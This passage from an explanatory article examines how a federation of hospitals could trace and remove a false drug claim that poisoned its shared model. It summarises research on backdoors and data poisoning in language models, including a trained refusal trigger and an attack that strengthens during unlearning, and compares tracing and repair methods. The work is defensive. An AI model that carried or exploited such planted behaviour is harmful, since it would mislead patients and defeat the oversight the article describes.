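TraceFL named the right participant about 99% of the time and took 3.7 seconds on average. The tests covered image and text classifiers, including a GPT model with 117 million parameters, and federations of up to 1,000 participants. In one series of tests, one participant out of ten had wrong labels for one category. TraceFL found that participant in 99.3% of cases, while the older FedDebug did so in 32% of cases on the image tasks. The researchers caution that their method may not transfer directly to text generation.

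*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to generated text. The system computes a score for each token from selected layers near the end of the model and adds the scores over the whole answer. The tests used models with 270 million to 1 billion parameters and medical, financial, mathematical and coding data. Two of six participants had learned to give a fixed refusal after a trigger phrase. ProToken traced the refusal correctly 98.6% of the time on average, although accuracy was as low as 40% in some early measurements, when the models had barely learned the trigger. With 55 participants, 25 of them poisoned, accuracy stayed above 92%. Each trace took one to two seconds.

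The task was easier than it looks from these percentages. A trace counted as correct if it named either of the two culprits, so a random guess among six participants would succeed a third of the time. An identical refusal is also much easier to trace than one wrong sentence in an otherwise ordinary leaflet.

By round 40, every hospital starts from a shared model that already contains the claim, so all ten local models will tend to produce it. Hospital 4's new push towards the falsehood has also shrunk to about a twentieth of its original size. The coordinator should therefore run the trace on the ten local models from round 12, if it kept them. With secure aggregation, it would never have seen them separately.

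Storing the contributions takes little space when hospitals train only adapters. An adapter with 10 million parameters takes about 20 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 400 contributions need 8 gigabytes. The same number of full updates to an 8-billion-parameter model would need 6.4 terabytes. Either archive could help an intruder reconstruct patient records, so the hospitals should encrypt it and agree when to delete it.

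A trace that points to Hospital 4 doesn't show bad faith. The hospital's staff can search round 12's dataset list, find the altered entry and compare it with an older copy. The other hospitals then search for the same text, and all of them recheck whatever else they took from the service.

### Removing the claim

The hospitals can restart from version 11 without the false entry and repeat 29 rounds. Federated unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) distinguishes between removing a participant, some of its examples, and a whole category. Hospital 4 needs to remove only one document, but many methods for recovering from poisoning remove everything a participant contributed.

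The simplest method subtracts the attacker's past updates from the shared model. *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for models that classify road conditions, does this by storing a running total for each participant. According to the paper, the result is only an approximation because each version of the model influences what the other participants learn next.

The drug model shows how large the error can be. If nobody contradicts the claim, Hospital 4's past contributions to x add up to exactly 0.95, and subtracting them brings x back to zero. If three other hospitals have contrary records, they hold x at 0.25, but Hospital 4's contributions over 29 rounds add up to about 2.24. Subtracting those leaves x at about −2, twice as far from the truth as the original falsehood and in the opposite direction. This happens because the other hospitals' corrections stay in the model after the error they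 were correcting is removed.

Other methods reconstruct what would have happened without the attacker. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes one technique that stores the models and updates from every round, and a later one that saves memory by keeping only selected information. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a server that uses such records to estimate the honest participants' updates. The server can't do this if the attack comes in the first window of training, because it has no earlier reference values.

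*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FAUN, a method for repairing a poisoned model using only the attackers' most recent updates. FAUN averages these updates and adjusts the average to cause as much damage as possible on a small clean dataset. The server subtracts the result for a few rounds while the honest participants continue training. In the main test, 6 of 20 participants had planted a backdoor in a small handwritten-digit classifier.

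| Method | Backdoor success after repair | Accuracy on clean images | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 |

Two of the methods meant to be faster than full retraining took longer, but the survey reports that FedEraser is up to four times faster, so a federation should measure the saving on its own system before relying on it. FAUN also worked on a simple news classifier and on ResNet-18, a larger image network with about 11 million parameters. It assumes that the server has already identified the attackers, and its clean dataset would have to include the new drug to be of much use against this claim.

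Results for large language models are less encouraging. *FIRM* (Shah, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Participants that hold unwanted material train adapters to forget it, while others train adapters to preserve their knowledge. The server merges the adapters and gives more weight to the parameters that matter most for each participant's data.

In one test, a model had learned facts about 200 invented authors, and the team used FIRM to try to remove the facts about two of them. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the model's answers about those two and the original answers fell from 96.7% to 70.0%, while the overlap for the authors it was meant to retain stayed at 95.6%. An older method, FULM, reduced the overlap to 43.7% for the two authors, but also reduced it to 67.8% for the others. FIRM did better at removing passages from the Harry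 Potter books. The score on questions about them fell from 50.6% to zero, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 61.1% to 58.6%.

In one measured setup, estimating which parameters mattered took about 16 minutes per participant and merging took 217 seconds, in addition to the local training. Hospital 4 could take part in this procedure because it is honest and still has the document, but an attacker would have no reason to cooperate. Shah and colleagues leave defence against poisoned updates for later work. The hospitals also want the model to warn dialysis patients about the drug, not just stop recommending it, so forgetting alone is not enough.

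Removal can also make planted behaviour worse. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack on image classifiers that becomes stronger when the operator removes certain clean-looking examples, in some cases more than doubling its success rate. The hospitals should therefore repeat all their tests on the repaired model, including those of open-ended leaflets and treatment decisions, and compare the results with version 11's.

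### Whether clean training is enough

If the hospitals delete the false entry and continue training, the model may still retain the claim. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) reports that further training on the remaining participants' data easily removed backdoors, because the data conflicted with the backdoors. It warns that this result is weak evidence about removing material that shares information with the remaining data, because such material is harder to remove.

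A false claim in a data void may not conflict with any training data. In the drug model, x stays at 0.95 for as long as nobody has records on the question. The image experiments by Wei and colleagues showed that real networks forget things when they train on other subjects, but the hospitals can't count on it. If one hospital trains on the correct advice, x falls by a tenth in each round and takes 22 rounds to drop below 0.1. If all ten add the corrected entry, the same arithmetic predicts a full repair in one round. That is surely too optimistic, but the repair should be faster when more hospitals add the correction.

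So clean training should include text that contradicts the claim, preferably at every hospital. Even that may not be enough. In the earlier experiments with false capitals, retraining on the truth restored one small model's direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them. For a dangerous claim about a drug, restarting from version 11 with the corrected entry is safer, if the hospitals have the resources.

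### Different federations, different checks

No experiment has compared complete sets of checks across different kinds of federation. The arrangements below follow from what each kind can see and enforce.

| | Ten hospitals | Allied states that are partly rivals | Open network of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest way in | A false public source or an intruder | A member state or its staff | Many phones under one attacker's control |
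| Checks before averaging | Provenance records, source comparison, and updates visible to a trusted coordinator | Each state's own filters, and screening in hardware that all have inspected | Limits on the size of hidden updates |
| Checks after averaging | Shared critical facts and secret questions from each hospital | Secret tests by every state | Extensive tests by the operator |
| Repair | Trace, correct the source and retrain | Return to a version that all states hold, then investigate | Return to an earlier version and tighten the limits |

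**A small trusted consortium** gains the most from cooperation. The hospitals can show a coordinator their updates under a duty of confidentiality, question each other and correct a bad source together. The checks mainly take staff time, and the work is uneven. The hospital with the only kidney specialists will review more than its share, and a small clinic may struggle to keep proper records. A joint budget, with members contributing in proportion to their size, would be fairer than leaving each to pay for its own checks. Patients bear the harm when the checks miss a falsehood.

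**Allied states** can't assume that a partner wants the error found. Whoever runs the coordinator can alter the model, so several states should operate it jointly and each should keep every released version. A trace that names one state is in effect an accusation, and that state may refuse to open its files. The right to pause a release over one reproducible failure is therefore especially useful, because a state can invoke it without proving who caused the error. Each state pays for its own analysts and duplicates much of the others' work. All of them lose training rounds in a rollback, and a state with unusual sources may also lose influence over the model. A miss does the most harm to the people who act on a false warning or never receive a true one.

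In **an open network of devices**, the operator has nobody to question and no dependable identity to trace. It can limit each phone's influence and test the shared model thoroughly, but it can't make an attacker's phone run a document filter. Removing a planted falsehood is harder still in networks without a central server. *Priority-Aware Learning-Unlearning Correction for Dynamic Decentralized LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that many unlearning methods need a server, stored updates or something close to retraining, while the devices may hold only their current adapters. A company that runs such a network pays for the tests and servers, and the phones' owners contribute battery power and data traffic, including for any training rounds lost to a rollback. Owners who speak a less common language may also be left with errors in the model, because limits that restrain an attacker also restrain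 the few phones that could correct them.
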